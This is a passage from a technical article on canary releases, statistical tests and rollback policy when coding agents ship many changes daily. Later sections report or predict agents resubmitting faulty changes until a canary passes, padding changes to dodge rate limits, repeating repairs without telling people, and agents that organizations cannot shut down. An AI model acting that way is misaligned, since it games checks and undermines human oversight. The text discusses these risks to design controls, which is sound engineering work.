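| 1 request in 10 million, new log message | 35 days | 7 days | 1.7 days |

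Improving the signal usually saves more time than increasing the traffic. For the rare fault, finding a log message that appears only when the fault occurs cuts the wait on a 5% canary from four hours to 50 minutes, without exposing more customers.

If the shop settles on one failure in 10,000 with a clean signal, and allows five minutes for delayed effects and five for the alarm, the soak time is an hour. That is five times the interval between its releases, so changes would start to queue. The shop could cut the soak to about 20 minutes by spending a minute or two at 5%, which is long enough to catch loud faults, and the rest at 25%.

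A canary run at four in the morning handles fewer requests than one run at an average hour, so it should run until it has handled the required number of requests, even if that takes more than an hour. It will still miss faults that appear only under heavy load. To catch the one-in-10-million fault, the shop has to keep monitoring after full release. By the time it can expect to see a failure, about 200 newer changes will be running alongside the faulty one.

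## Running canaries when agents ship many changes

The shop releases a change every 12 minutes, and even a short soak takes 20. It has to decide which changes get a careful canary and how to fit the others around them. For a single change, the procedure is:

1. Sort the change by risk.
2. Choose how much traffic the canary gets and how long each stage lasts.
3. Start the canary and, at the same moment, a control of the same size that runs the old version on fresh servers.
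4. Compare the two.
5. Advance to a larger share, hold at the current one, or withdraw the change.

The shop should sort by the files and database tables that a change touches, not by the agent's own description, which may be mistaken.

The discount change affects prices, so the shop runs it in a separate canary. For the first two minutes, the canary takes 5% of traffic and the shop watches only for crashes and failed requests. Google recommends starting with the clearest signals and adding noisier ones when the canary is larger. The shop then raises the share to 25%, and a wrongly priced order arrives every 100 seconds on average. The canary fails the price rule, so the shop withdraws the change. The shop would instead hold the change if the results were unclear, for example if the control was also failing because the payment provider was having trouble.

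If we ignore background errors, the loud fault would use up the month's error budget in 3.6 hours at full release and in 72 hours on a 5% canary. Google notes that a small enough canary can run all the time without endangering the service level objective. For the shop, the largest such canary is 0.08% of traffic, because the objective allows 0.1% of requests to fail and 0.02% already do. Every request to that canary could fail all month and the shop would still meet its objective. But the canary would get only 576 requests an hour, so it would take 52 hours to receive the 30,000 requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing the rare fault at least once.

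### How the comparison works

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that Google used to evaluate hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The release tool deploys a change to some servers, then sends the service lists of the canary and control processes and the time period to compare. The service fetches the signals for both groups and runs checks, such as testing whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. It needs at least five minutes of data.

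If any check fails, the verdict is "fail". The service gives no score or probability, so teams don't have to write their own rules for borderline results. It never changes anything in production itself, and the release tool acts on the verdict.

The service learns how each program normally behaves during a release, so a team can use it without choosing any thresholds. If a check usually fails for a program, the service ignores that failure. However, a new version that does a much better job but takes twice as long may fail in every location. Retrying a dangerous release can also lead the service to accept it.

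Spinnaker's canary tool, Kayenta, uses a score instead. Google and Netflix developed it together, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* sets out four steps. The tool checks that it has data for both groups, then cleans the data, for example by replacing missing error counts with zero. It tests each metric for a significant difference between canary and control. Finally, it calculates the score, which for a single group of metrics is:

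score = 100 × metrics that pass / all metrics

Spinnaker's suggested starting point is three one-hour runs. The canary fails at once if any run scores below 75, and the last run must score at least 95. With 20 metrics in one group, a single failure gives a score of 95, which passes. The price rule could fail in every run and the shop would still release the wrong discount, unless someone had marked that metric as critical. In Google's service, the same failure would stop the release.

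Each run also needs at least 50 measurements per metric, which takes 50 minutes at one a minute. Measuring every ten seconds cuts the wait to just over eight minutes, but the canary handles only a sixth as many requests in that time, so a rare fault is no easier to see.

Both systems compare groups of servers, so the servers should differ only in the version they run. Old production servers make a poor control because their caches are already full and their memory use has had time to grow. A server that has been running for a day usually holds more memory than one that has just started, so a canary with a memory leak can look better than the old version for hours. If the control servers are started at the same time as the canary, both groups begin with similar memory use, and the leak shows as a widening gap between them.

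*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes a similar system at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. The system rolls back a release soon after a check starts to fail, but waits longer before advancing one. At first, any failed check triggered a rollback, so unreliable metrics caused many unnecessary rollbacks. The company now sorts checks into three levels. If a critical check fails, the system rolls back the release. If a warning check fails, it calls the responsible engineer. A debug check only records its result. A new check can start at the debug level and move up once it has proved accurate, which suits checks written by agents because they shouldn't be trusted to trigger rollbacks at first.

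Evidence that canaries prevent outages comes mostly from companies' own estimates:

- Davidovič and Beyer believe that Google's service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem. Groups at Google that didn't use it had noticeably more postmortems, though they may have differed in other ways.
- The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*.
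- CloudKitchens says that its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. It doesn't report how often they blocked good ones.

### Checking the results early

Each extra check of an ordinary statistical test increases the overall chance of a false alarm, and a canary that ran forever would eventually raise one.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, and tested each after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests with a 5% threshold raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the canaries. Netflix's sequential test raised none. Its guarantee covers the whole canary:

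P(an alarm at any time, if the versions are the same) ≤ α

Here α is the false alarm rate the team has chosen. The test for error counts in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* works like a bet. If the canary and the control get equal traffic and are equally good, the next failure is equally likely to come from either.

A gambler starts with $1. Before each failure, he bets 90% of his money that it will come from the canary and 10% that it will come from the control, and a winning stake doubles. A canary failure multiplies his money by 1.8, and a control failure multiplies it by 0.2. These average to 1, so the bet is fair if the versions are equal. In a fair game, the chance of turning $1 into $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long he plays. The shop can therefore update the bet after every failure and raise an alarm when the money reaches $1,000, with a false alarm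 rate of at most 0.1%. At 120 canaries a day, that is about one false alarm every eight days.

The loud fault causes two failures a second in a 5% canary and almost none in the control. Twelve canary failures in a row, which take about six seconds, turn $1 into more than $1,000 and set off the alarm.

With the rare fault, only 60% of failures come from the canary, so a gambler who puts 90% on the canary would lose his money. The real test avoids this by averaging over many bets. But even the best bet for this fault, 60% on the canary, would typically take about 19 hours to reach $1,000.

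The faults Netflix detected in 11 and 65 seconds were much closer to the obvious one. In the 65-second case, films started late, and the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of delays instead of the average, because extra delay matters most to customers whose connections are already slow. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* reports that the test took less than a second to catch a bug affecting about 60% of devices at a streaming company.

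Sequential tests can also end a good canary early. The team sets the largest difference it would tolerate and advances the change once the test has ruled out anything larger. Engineers can also safely extend a canary whose result is unclear, whereas with an ordinary test that would be another form of repeated testing.

The guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't stop a bad change from passing on a later attempt. Suppose a canary catches a certain fault 80% of the time. If an agent submits the same faulty change five times, the chance of it passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The shop should refuse to test an unchanged release again unless a person has found a reason to distrust the first result.

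### Too many changes for one canary at a time

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Overlapping canaries can distort each other's results, and they make it hard for engineers to track what is running when something goes wrong.

A 5% canary needs about four hours to detect the rare fault, so six fit in a day. The shop's 120 changes would have to go through in bundles of 20. If 1% of changes are bad, the chance that a bundle contains at least one is:

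1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

About one bundle a day therefore contains a bad change. To find it, the shop can run a canary with half of the bundle, then with half of whichever part contains the bad change, and so on. This takes up to five more canaries of four hours each, which adds up to 20 hours of testing to a day already filled by canaries for the six bundles.

Cleverer bundling can't solve this. A canary gives one answer, pass or fail. By a standard result in information theory, the average number of such answers needed to identify every bad change in a day is at least:

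120 × (−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99) ≈ 9.7

Only six are available. However, the calculation assumes that every canary takes four hours. A loud fault that appears within a minute in the full bundle will appear just as quickly in the half that contains it. The shop could find that fault in about five minutes, so only slow faults block the queue.

Giving every change its own canary doesn't work either. With 120 canaries starting each day and each lasting four hours, 20 run at once. At 5% of traffic each, they take all of it and leave none for a control. Making them smaller doesn't help, because each then has to run longer to handle the same number of requests. A four-hour canary at 5% handles 144,000 requests, so 120 of them need 17.28 million, the shop's entire daily traffic.

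Some companies already merge this many agent-written changes. Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality* quotes one that was merging about 120 a day by March 2026. Its agents had worked in more than 200 code repositories, so each repository got less than one change a day on average. If the company releases each repository separately, it may have no queue. The shop has a queue because all its changes go to the same service.

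### Ways to shorten the queue

| Approach | What the shop gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles | Fewer canaries | One bad change holds back the good ones |
| Separate feature flags | One request can test many changes | Flags don't isolate crashes, memory leaks or database changes |
| Isolated user groups | Several canaries can run side by side | Each canary sees only some customers |
| Shorter soaks for low-risk changes | Most changes finish in minutes | Rare faults in those changes get through |
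| A limit on agents' release rate | Fewer faults and a shorter queue | Useful work waits |

With bundles of 20, the shop would hold back about 21 good changes a day because they shared a bundle with a bad one. Changes in a bundle can also hide each other's effects. If one makes checkout 10 milliseconds faster and another makes it 10 milliseconds slower, the canary shows no difference.

With feature flags, the shop can get more evidence from the same traffic. Suppose there are 20 changes, each behind a flag that is on for a separate random 5% of customers. Customers then get one new change on average, and 36% get none. For each flag, the shop compares customers who have it on with those who have it off, so every request counts toward all 20 comparisons.

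This works until one of the changes is very bad. If one flag contains the loud fault, 1% of all requests fail. Each of the other groups, with 36,000 requests an hour, gets about 360 extra failures, compared with the 3.6 that the rare fault would add. These extra failures hide small effects in the other comparisons until someone turns off the faulty flag. All the changes also run in the same program, so if one of them crashes a server, every customer on that server is affected and the flags don't identify the cause.

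Isolated groups avoid this by giving each set of customers its own servers. With five groups, the shop could run five canaries at once, each with a quarter of its group's traffic, or 5% of the total. If each canary takes four hours, the shop could run 30 a day with four changes in each, which lowers the chance that a bundle contains a bad change to 4%. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, divides one of its main systems this way and updates its free customers first. In one week in 2026, it released new versions more than 50 times, often starting one release before the previous one had finished.

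Shorter soaks help most if the shop can tell which changes are risky. Suppose, as before, that the riskiest 12 changes of the day contain half of the bad ones. Each of those 12 gets its own one-hour canary, with two minutes at 5% of traffic and 58 minutes at 25%. Each canary then serves about 175,000 requests, more than it would in four hours at 5%. The other 108 changes go through in 27 bundles of four, with 15 minutes for each bundle.

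The total is under 19 hours, which leaves about five hours for tracing faults. A bundle handles about 40,000 requests in 15 minutes. That is enough to reveal a fault that affects one request in 10,000 if the fault produces a new log message, but not if it only adds to ordinary errors.

Limiting agents' releases is useful as a last resort. A team could stop agents from submitting more changes while too many are waiting, and lower the limit when a bad release has used up much of the month's error budget. It should also limit the size of each change, because agents may respond to a limit on number alone by submitting larger changes, which are harder to test and undo.

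Sorting by risk is probably the best place for the shop to start, because it needs no new servers and fits the whole day's changes into one queue. Flags are worth adding for new features, which often need them anyway. Isolated groups take much more work and are easier to justify for a company with Cloudflare's traffic.

### Configuration and data files

Canaries protect a service only from changes that go through them. On November 18, 2025, a data file caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. The file listed the traits of a request that a machine learning model used to tell bots from people. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and each new copy went to the whole network at once so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

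Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made the query return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit for the software that handles customers' traffic. The software crashed, and websites began to show errors at 11:28.

Engineers had been releasing the permission change gradually, which made the problem harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on whether the part of the database that ran the query had been updated, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers first suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The database itself worked throughout, and the failure was in a different program that used its output, so comparing errors between the database's updated and old parts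 would not have revealed the problem.

For some customers, an older version of the traffic software returned no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real people.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that new software was already released in stages, first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, while configuration changes reached the network in seconds. One such change caused an outage on December 5. Cloudflare has since built a tool that releases configuration and data files in stages and can reverse them automatically. Software that can't read a new file now keeps using the last good one where possible.

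An agent could easily make a permission change like Cloudflare's, because a database's permissions don't show that a bot filter elsewhere depends on them. Cloudflare doesn't say that an agent made its change.

The shop might have a price list that a program rebuilds every hour. The shop can send each new list to a few servers first and compare their orders with those from servers still using the old list. If a file changes every five minutes, its canary has to finish in less than five minutes, which is still long enough to catch a crash when the file loads.

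### A new model or prompt for the coding agent

A new model or instructions can affect all the code an agent writes from then on, so the shop should test them with a canary too. It gives a random share of tickets to the updated agent, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares the resulting changes. The share can be large, perhaps half, because each change still goes through its own checks and canary.

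The main difficulty is that the shop has far fewer tickets than requests. Suppose the new model raises the share of bad changes from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% false alarm rate, the shop needs about 800 changes from the new model. Collecting them takes 13 days if the model gets half of the tickets and 67 days if it gets a tenth. The shop can also count only the bad changes that someone discovers.

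Problems that occur more often give an earlier warning. *Canary Model Upgrades for AI Coding Agents Without Surprise Regressions*, by the software blogger negiadventures (2026), suggests looking for edits that touch more code than necessary, instructions the agent doesn't follow, and extra cleanup by reviewers. The shop could also count failed builds and failed canaries.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes stricter rules for agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. The new version must not change during its canary, because it would then no longer be the version that passed the earlier checks. Those checks must use tasks that weren't used to develop it. Lonkar also compares important abilities with those of a fixed reference version, not just the previous one. If the shop accepted ten upgrades in a row, each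 2% worse than the one before, no single drop would look serious, but the last version would be 18% worse than the original.

Lonkar tested the statistics in simulations, not on a working agent. In the simulations with the most biased automatic evaluator, a rule that used its scores without checking them for bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. A rule that first measured the evaluator's bias against a separate reference accepted none. The shop would run a similar risk if one model graded another's code and no person checked a sample of the grades.

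### Why a canary can pass a bad change

Small services often have too little traffic for a canary, and the canary can take too large a share of it. Dauginis and Chen give the example of a service with two servers. Adding one server for the canary and one for the control gives the canary a quarter of the traffic, which is a lot to risk on an untested version. CloudKitchens now sets the canary's share in its load balancer, so the share no longer depends on the number of servers. The company also switched to a statistical test for failure rates that works better with small counts.

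A canary with no traffic may pass. Spinnaker doesn't automatically fail a canary when a metric has no data, since a healthy version may have no errors to count. The metric is also empty for a canary that never received an order. The shop should require a minimum number of both requests and orders before any change to checkout can advance.

The canary's users may also differ from the other users. Employees are a convenient first group, but at the shop they might all live in one country and pay with the same staff account. Customers on the free plan don't use paid features. Starting with these groups limits the harm from obvious faults, but the shop still needs a later stage with randomly chosen customers.

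Shared data can make a bad canary look better than the control. At CloudKitchens, some new versions stored data in a format that the old version couldn't read. The canary had fewer errors than the control because only the canary could read the new format. This could also happen at the shop if the canary saved a basket in a new format and the customer's next click went to an old server.

Keeping each customer on one version for the whole visit prevents some of these errors, but not errors in data that many customers share. Google therefore recommends checking fixed limits, such as the service level objective, alongside the comparison. If the control suddenly gets worse after a canary starts, the shop should suspect the canary. For a change to a front-end program, Davidovič and Beyer also compare the back-end servers that receive the canary's requests with those that receive the control's.

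If an agent accidentally deletes the page for returning goods, the canary has no figures for that page to compare, and the missing figures don't show whether the deletion was intentional. CloudKitchens deals with this by following its most important operations from start to finish and counting how many succeed. The shop could do the same for orders, payments and returns.

The shop can test its canary system with two exercises that Davidovich and Chamley recommend. In the first, the canary runs the same version as the control, so any alarm is false. In the second, the canary runs a version with a known fault and should fail. The shop's three faults would work well for the second exercise, and the silent one would show whether anyone had connected the price rule to the canary system.

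Even a canary that works perfectly will miss problems that take days to appear. A customer may not return a wrongly described item for two weeks, and an overnight job may not process the canary's orders until the new version is on every server. If the shop records which version handled each order, it can still compare the two versions later. By then, the change will have reached all customers, and hundreds of newer changes may depend on it.

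## Rolling back, and deciding who may do it

The shop can undo a bad change in four ways. The times in this table are guesses for a service of its size, and the third column shows how many requests the loud fault would break at full traffic before each method takes effect.

| Method | Time | Failed requests | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the feature flag | 30 seconds | 1,200 | One behavior |
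| Move traffic to servers still running the old version | 1 minute | 2,400 | Everything newer than that version |
| Put the old package back on the servers | 10 minutes | 24,000 | Everything newer than that package |
| Revert the change in the source code and rebuild | 45 minutes | 108,000 | One change |

A flag is the fastest and most precise way to roll back, but the team has to build it in before the release. Adding one during an outage takes a deployment, as paddo points out, which the team was hoping to avoid. The old behavior also has to keep working while the flag is on. An agent told to clean up unused code might delete the old code, so the team should run its tests with the flag both on and off until it retires the flag.

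Whoever uses a feature flag also has to pick the right one. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) describes an agent that was moving feature flags to a new provider for Rootly, Rousseau's incident-management company. The agent's code was correct and passed its tests, but the agent flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system, and a feature stayed broken for hours in the company's test environment.

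Moving traffic back to the old version is easy during a canary, because most servers still run it. After full release, the shop has to pay for a second set of servers to keep this option. Those servers should run a version from a few hours earlier that has finished its soak, rather than the previous version, which is only 12 minutes older than the current one. They also need some regular traffic, or their caches will be empty when all the customers arrive at once.

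Rolling back requires the old package, the settings that went with it, and data that the old code can still read. Amazon starts each release on a single server, so old and new code run side by side for a while. Graphite notes that this tests whether they are compatible in both directions.

Neither method removes the fault from the source code, so the shop's next release, 12 minutes later, would bring it back. Someone has to pause releases until the source is fixed or the flag is off.

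The shop can rehearse by rolling back a healthy release once a week, timing it, and placing a few test orders on the old version. A rehearsal should use the current flags and a copy of current data, since the old code would run with those in a real incident. Some organizations write a plan for each release. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *CDSP 1 0 DIBRG* (2023), a plan for a single software patch, covers who does what when withdrawing the patch and how to return to an earlier version or data set. People can't write 120 such plans a day, but the shop could keep one for each kind of change and have agents fill in the details.

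### Later changes on top of a fault

If the shop finds a fault after two days, 240 newer changes will have been released since. Restoring the two-day-old package would remove all of them. If a tenth were bug fixes, 24 old bugs would return, perhaps including a security hole.

Reverting only the faulty change avoids this, provided that no later change relies on it. If each later change has a probability r of relying on it, the chance that none of n later changes does is:

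(1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose r, the chance that a later change relies directly on the faulty one, is 1%. An hour after release, with five later changes, the chance of a clean revert is 95%. After two days, it is 67% for the old team, which released 20 changes a day, and 9% for the shop now, which has released 240 changes in that time. On average, 2.4 of those 240 changes rely directly on the faulty one. Others rely on those, and if the same 1% applies to every pair of changes, nine or ten will be affected in all.

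The discount change, for example, might include a function that decides whether a basket qualifies. The next day, an agent working on refunds uses that function. If the shop then reverts the discount, the refund code no longer builds, and the failure shows up immediately. It would be worse if the refund code instead expected every order to have a discount entry. The revert would build and pass its tests, but refunds would fail two weeks later when customers started returning goods.

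Agents can make reverts easier by splitting their work. An agent asked to add a discount should not tidy up the pricing code in the same pull request, because reverting the discount would also undo the tidying. It can also release any new function the discount needs first, with nothing using it, and then turn on the discount behind a flag in a second change. If the discount is wrong, the shop can remove it and keep the function for the refund code.

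The shop should also test in advance whether it can revert recent changes. Each night, a program could revert every change from the past two days, one at a time, on a separate copy of the code, and run the tests. At ten minutes each, 240 trials take 40 hours of computing, or two hours on 20 machines. The shop then has a list of the changes it can no longer remove individually. Passing this test doesn't prove that a revert is safe, as the refund example shows, but if a revert fails, the team knows in advance that it will need another way to deal with a fault in that change.

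Sometimes fixing forward is better even when the flag works. Suppose the shop discovers the wrong discount after full release. Each hour, 144 customers get about $4.70 too much, which costs the shop about $677. Turning off the flag would stop that, but it would also take the correct discount from 2,160 customers an hour who were promised it. The shop would do better to leave the discount on for an hour or two while an agent writes a patch and it goes through a canary. If a fault breaks checkout, the shop should turn off the flag first and write the patch afterwards.

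### Changing a database in stages

Old code can run again only if the database still has what it expects. Suppose the orders table has one column, "total", for goods and delivery together, and the shop wants separate "goods" and "delivery" columns. If one change replaces the old column with the new ones, every earlier version of the order service stops working. The shop can instead add the new columns, move the data, and remove the old column last:

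| Step | What happens | Which code can the shop return to? |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The new columns appear, empty | Any earlier version |
| Write both | New orders fill all three columns | Any earlier version |
| Move | A program fills in the new columns for old orders | Any earlier version |
| Read the new columns | The service uses "goods" and "delivery" but still fills in "total" | Any earlier version |
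| Stop writing the old column | New orders leave "total" empty | Versions that read the new columns |
| Remove | "Total" disappears | Versions that no longer use "total" at all |

The new columns have to allow empty values, or the old code will fail when it saves an order without them. Before the service reads the new columns, a program should check that goods plus delivery equals the total for every order. If the shop rolls back to the oldest code, orders placed while that code is running will lack the new values, so the program that moves the data has to run again before the next attempt.

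The longer the shop waits before the fifth step, the longer it can fully roll back to the original code. If it waits two weeks, it can roll back at any time in those two weeks, but it must store each price twice during that time.

An agent asked to "split the total" may well do all six steps in one pull request. Its tests would probably pass, because test databases usually start empty with the newest structure, so the tests never run old code against the new tables. The agent may also supply an undo script that recreates the "total" column without its contents. The shop's pre-deployment checks could reject any change that removes a column less than two weeks after the code stopped using it.

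The same order works for data formats. The shop first releases code that can read both the old and new formats. It starts writing the new format only when it no longer expects to roll back to code that can't read it.

### A policy for automatic rollback

An automatic rollback saves the time an engineer would need to wake up, log in and understand the alarm. The messaging company Slack, where changes had triggered 73% of incidents, reported "dramatic improvement" after introducing automatic rollbacks, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025). Rousseau wants rollback at Rootly to start when a release uses up the error budget too fast, without waiting for a person to decide, but he says he "won't claim it works yet".

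The shop's policy might look like this:

1. Trigger: the canary breaks the price rule or fails significantly more often than the control, or a fast error-budget alert fires within two hours of full release.
2. Confirmation: for error rates, a second measurement from the load balancer has to agree within a minute, and the payment provider has to be working. A broken price rule needs no confirmation.
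3. Time limit: if the service hasn't recovered ten minutes after the trigger, the system calls an engineer.
4. Stop condition: the system makes one attempt. It doesn't go back past a database step that the old code can't handle, and it stops if failures increase.
5. Human override: the engineer on call can cancel a rollback, force one, or freeze all automatic actions with a single command.

The system rolls back to the newest version that finished its soak before the trouble began. It makes only one attempt, because otherwise it could keep rolling back through healthy versions when the real cause was a broken network.

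*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes a similar policy for agents that manage releases. An agent starts by only making recommendations, then acts with human approval, then acts alone within limits, such as rolling back a canary with at most 20% of traffic. In the last tier it can also advance releases and adjust flags by itself, with a kill switch and a continuous audit. A separate program checks each proposal against written rules and records the decision. The reported results are partly simulated, so they are less useful than the design.

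Their conditions for promotion would be too weak for the shop. An agent reaches the last tier after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no broken rules. The shop makes 100 deployments in 20 hours, and an agent that broke no rules in those 100 could still be breaking them in up to 3% of deployments, or more than three a day.

The sample code also checks the language model's confidence before it checks the hard limits. If a canary breaks a hard limit but the model's confidence is low, the system waits for a person. The shop should check hard limits first and use the model's judgment only for the remaining cases.

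### Needless rollbacks and late ones

How sure should the system be before it acts? Let q be the chance that the release is bad, h the number of failed requests that an immediate rollback prevents compared with waiting for an engineer, and c the cost of a needless rollback, in the same units. Rolling back is worthwhile if:

q > c / (c + h)

Suppose an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond, and the shop considers a needless canary rollback as bad as 100 failed requests. A loud fault in a 5% canary breaks 2,400 requests in that time, so the shop should roll back if q is above 4%. Alarms from the single detector described earlier are right 15% of the time, so even one of those justifies a rollback.

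At full traffic, a needless rollback does more harm because it may remove other changes. If the shop treats that harm as equal to 5,000 failed requests, the threshold for the loud fault is still only 9%, since waiting would cause 48,000 failures. The rare fault breaks just 24 requests in 20 minutes, so its threshold is above 99%. The shop should act almost at once on severe failures and leave slow ones to an engineer.

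In its annual letter for 2022, the payments company Stripe (2023) reports that it deployed its core payments interfaces 5,978 times that year. The system automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18.4%, or about three a day) because they failed Stripe's acceptance criteria. The interfaces were available more than 99.999% of the time.

Those releases had already been through a test suite that would take a single processor 50 days, so it would be surprising if nearly a fifth of them were bad. But paddo notes that Stripe has never said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. If 1% of the deployments were bad, at least 1,040 of the 1,100 rollbacks were needless. If 10% were bad, at least 502 were. Even 1,040 needless rollbacks could be worthwhile for a company that handled $817 billion in payments that year. Stripe's high availability doesn't show whether they were, because the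 company had many other defenses.

At Stripe's rate, the shop would have 22 rollbacks a day. At 20 minutes each, investigating them all would take over seven hours a day. An engineer could instead examine ten randomly chosen rollbacks a month in detail. If eight were unnecessary, the shop should look for an unreliable check before it loosens the whole policy.

### Knight Capital

A rollback can also make an incident worse. Knight Capital was a US trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The 2013 order from its regulator, the SEC, reconstructs what happened (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

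Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated the old function.

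Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The staged release gave no useful warning because orders carrying the flag began only on August 1. That morning, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without detecting that the customers' orders were already complete.

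While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. In total, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

Knight rolled its servers back to an earlier version, but the orders still had their new form. Stopping the flagged orders first would have made the old code safe. Trying the rollback on one server would probably have exposed the mistake, because that server would have started to flood the market with orders while the other six didn't. A fast automatic system with no stop condition could have made the same mistake on all seven within seconds.

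The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The shop therefore needs a way to stop taking orders altogether. It should also forbid agents from reusing an old flag for a new purpose, and check after each release that every server runs the intended version.

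### Agents as responders

Agents can now do much of the investigation that precedes a rollback. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one used by a team at Kiro, Amazon's coding-agent product. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm reported that a model's responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with the evidence, the explanations it had ruled out, and a recommended next step, so the engineer on call only had to decide what to do.

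The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and its accounts on Amazon's cloud are read-only. In ambiguous cases, the team asks models from three providers and collects more evidence when they disagree. In another incident, the agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that two isolated groups of servers had produced 96.5% of the errors, which made a general shortage of capacity a less likely cause. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often the agent is right.

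Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar setup for the systems that build and test the company's code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag turned on that morning, and Claude judged that the flag was safe to turn off. An engineer asked a colleague to turn it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. A separate agent, with an engineer's permissions, can raise or lower a flag's share of traffic during a release. Code fixes usually come as pull requests for the engineer on call to review.

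Finding the cause is harder than finding the evidence. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives an example in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk. The company's servers cache the work already done on each conversation. When they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, so requests to the servers roughly double just as errors appear. Each time Palcuie asked Claude about a graph of this, it concluded that traffic had grown and that the company needed more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. Adding the correction to its instructions helped with this case, but he found that Claude still confused correlation with cause in others.

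Palcuie had also seen Claude do better than he would have. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a rise in server errors. It found that about 200 accounts were sending exactly 22 images per request and belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created at the same time. He would have filed the errors as a bug, but they were a sign of fraud. Models have improved since then, and newer ones may confuse correlation and cause less often.

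A rollback needs less certainty about the cause than a repair does. An agent that notices errors starting just after a release has found only a correlation, but undoing the release tests whether it caused them. Palcuie advises rolling back if rollbacks are easy, then checking whether the errors fall. Adding servers to replace a lost cache, by contrast, costs money and leaves the fault in place, and it may look like a success because the errors decline for a while.

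### Should an agent act before a person does?

The software developer Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most on-call work, so they should investigate alarms, fix what they can, and call a person only for something truly new. He has started a company based on this idea. The argument is strongest at night, when a 20-minute wait for an engineer can cost more than the repair.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) agrees that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the one they can't. An agent may try to repair it, make it worse, and try again, so people join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did. They may even have to fight an agent that keeps acting. Suppose the shop's agent tries three 15-minute repairs before it calls anyone. The engineer starts 45 minutes late and has to work out which of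 the three are still in effect.

Hochstein is making a prediction and gives no example of an agent doing this to a production service. But simpler automation has caused comparable trouble. On October 19, 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon's cloud business were updating the records that direct traffic to its services. According to paddo, one copy stalled and then overwrote a newer plan with an outdated one, and the other copy's cleanup deleted the record that had just gone live. One database service was down for nearly three hours, and other services were affected for about 14 hours.

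Most of Hochstein's scenario depends on an agent making repeated attempts without a person watching. The shop can call an engineer when the agent starts to act instead of when it gives up. It can also allow only one responder at a time to change a service, cancel any plan older than a few minutes, and record each action where the agent can't edit it. Some engineers will then be woken for alarms that were easy to resolve, which Tane wants to avoid. For canary rollbacks, the shop can reasonably let the engineer sleep, because most customers are still on the old version.

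The freeze command has to work on agents too. Rousseau cites a survey by the security company Kiteworks in which 60% of organizations couldn't terminate a misbehaving agent. He also points out that agents often work under the account of the person who runs them, so their actions appear in the log as that person's. Each of the shop's agents should have its own account, which an engineer can disable during an incident without locking out a colleague.

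### Permission to diagnose, roll back and fix forward

An agent that diagnoses well hasn't shown that it repairs well, so the shop should grant each permission separately:

| Permission | What the agent has to get right | Likely harm if it is wrong | Rule at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Which evidence matters | Engineers pursue the wrong cause | Every incident, with read-only access |
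| Roll back | Which recent change to undo, and whether the old version still works | Good changes disappear, or old code meets data it can't read | One attempt, on a canary or a release less than two hours old |
| Fix forward | The cause and the remedy | A second fault on top of the first | The agent writes the patch, a person approves it, and it goes through a canary |

Read-only access still carries some risk. A large query can slow down a database that is already struggling, and logs may contain personal data. The shop can limit the size of the agent's queries and run them on a copy of the database. A wrong diagnosis can also mislead the people who read it. Palcuie warns that a new colleague would immediately accept Claude's claim that the servers needed more capacity. The agent should therefore give its explanation and state what evidence would disprove it.

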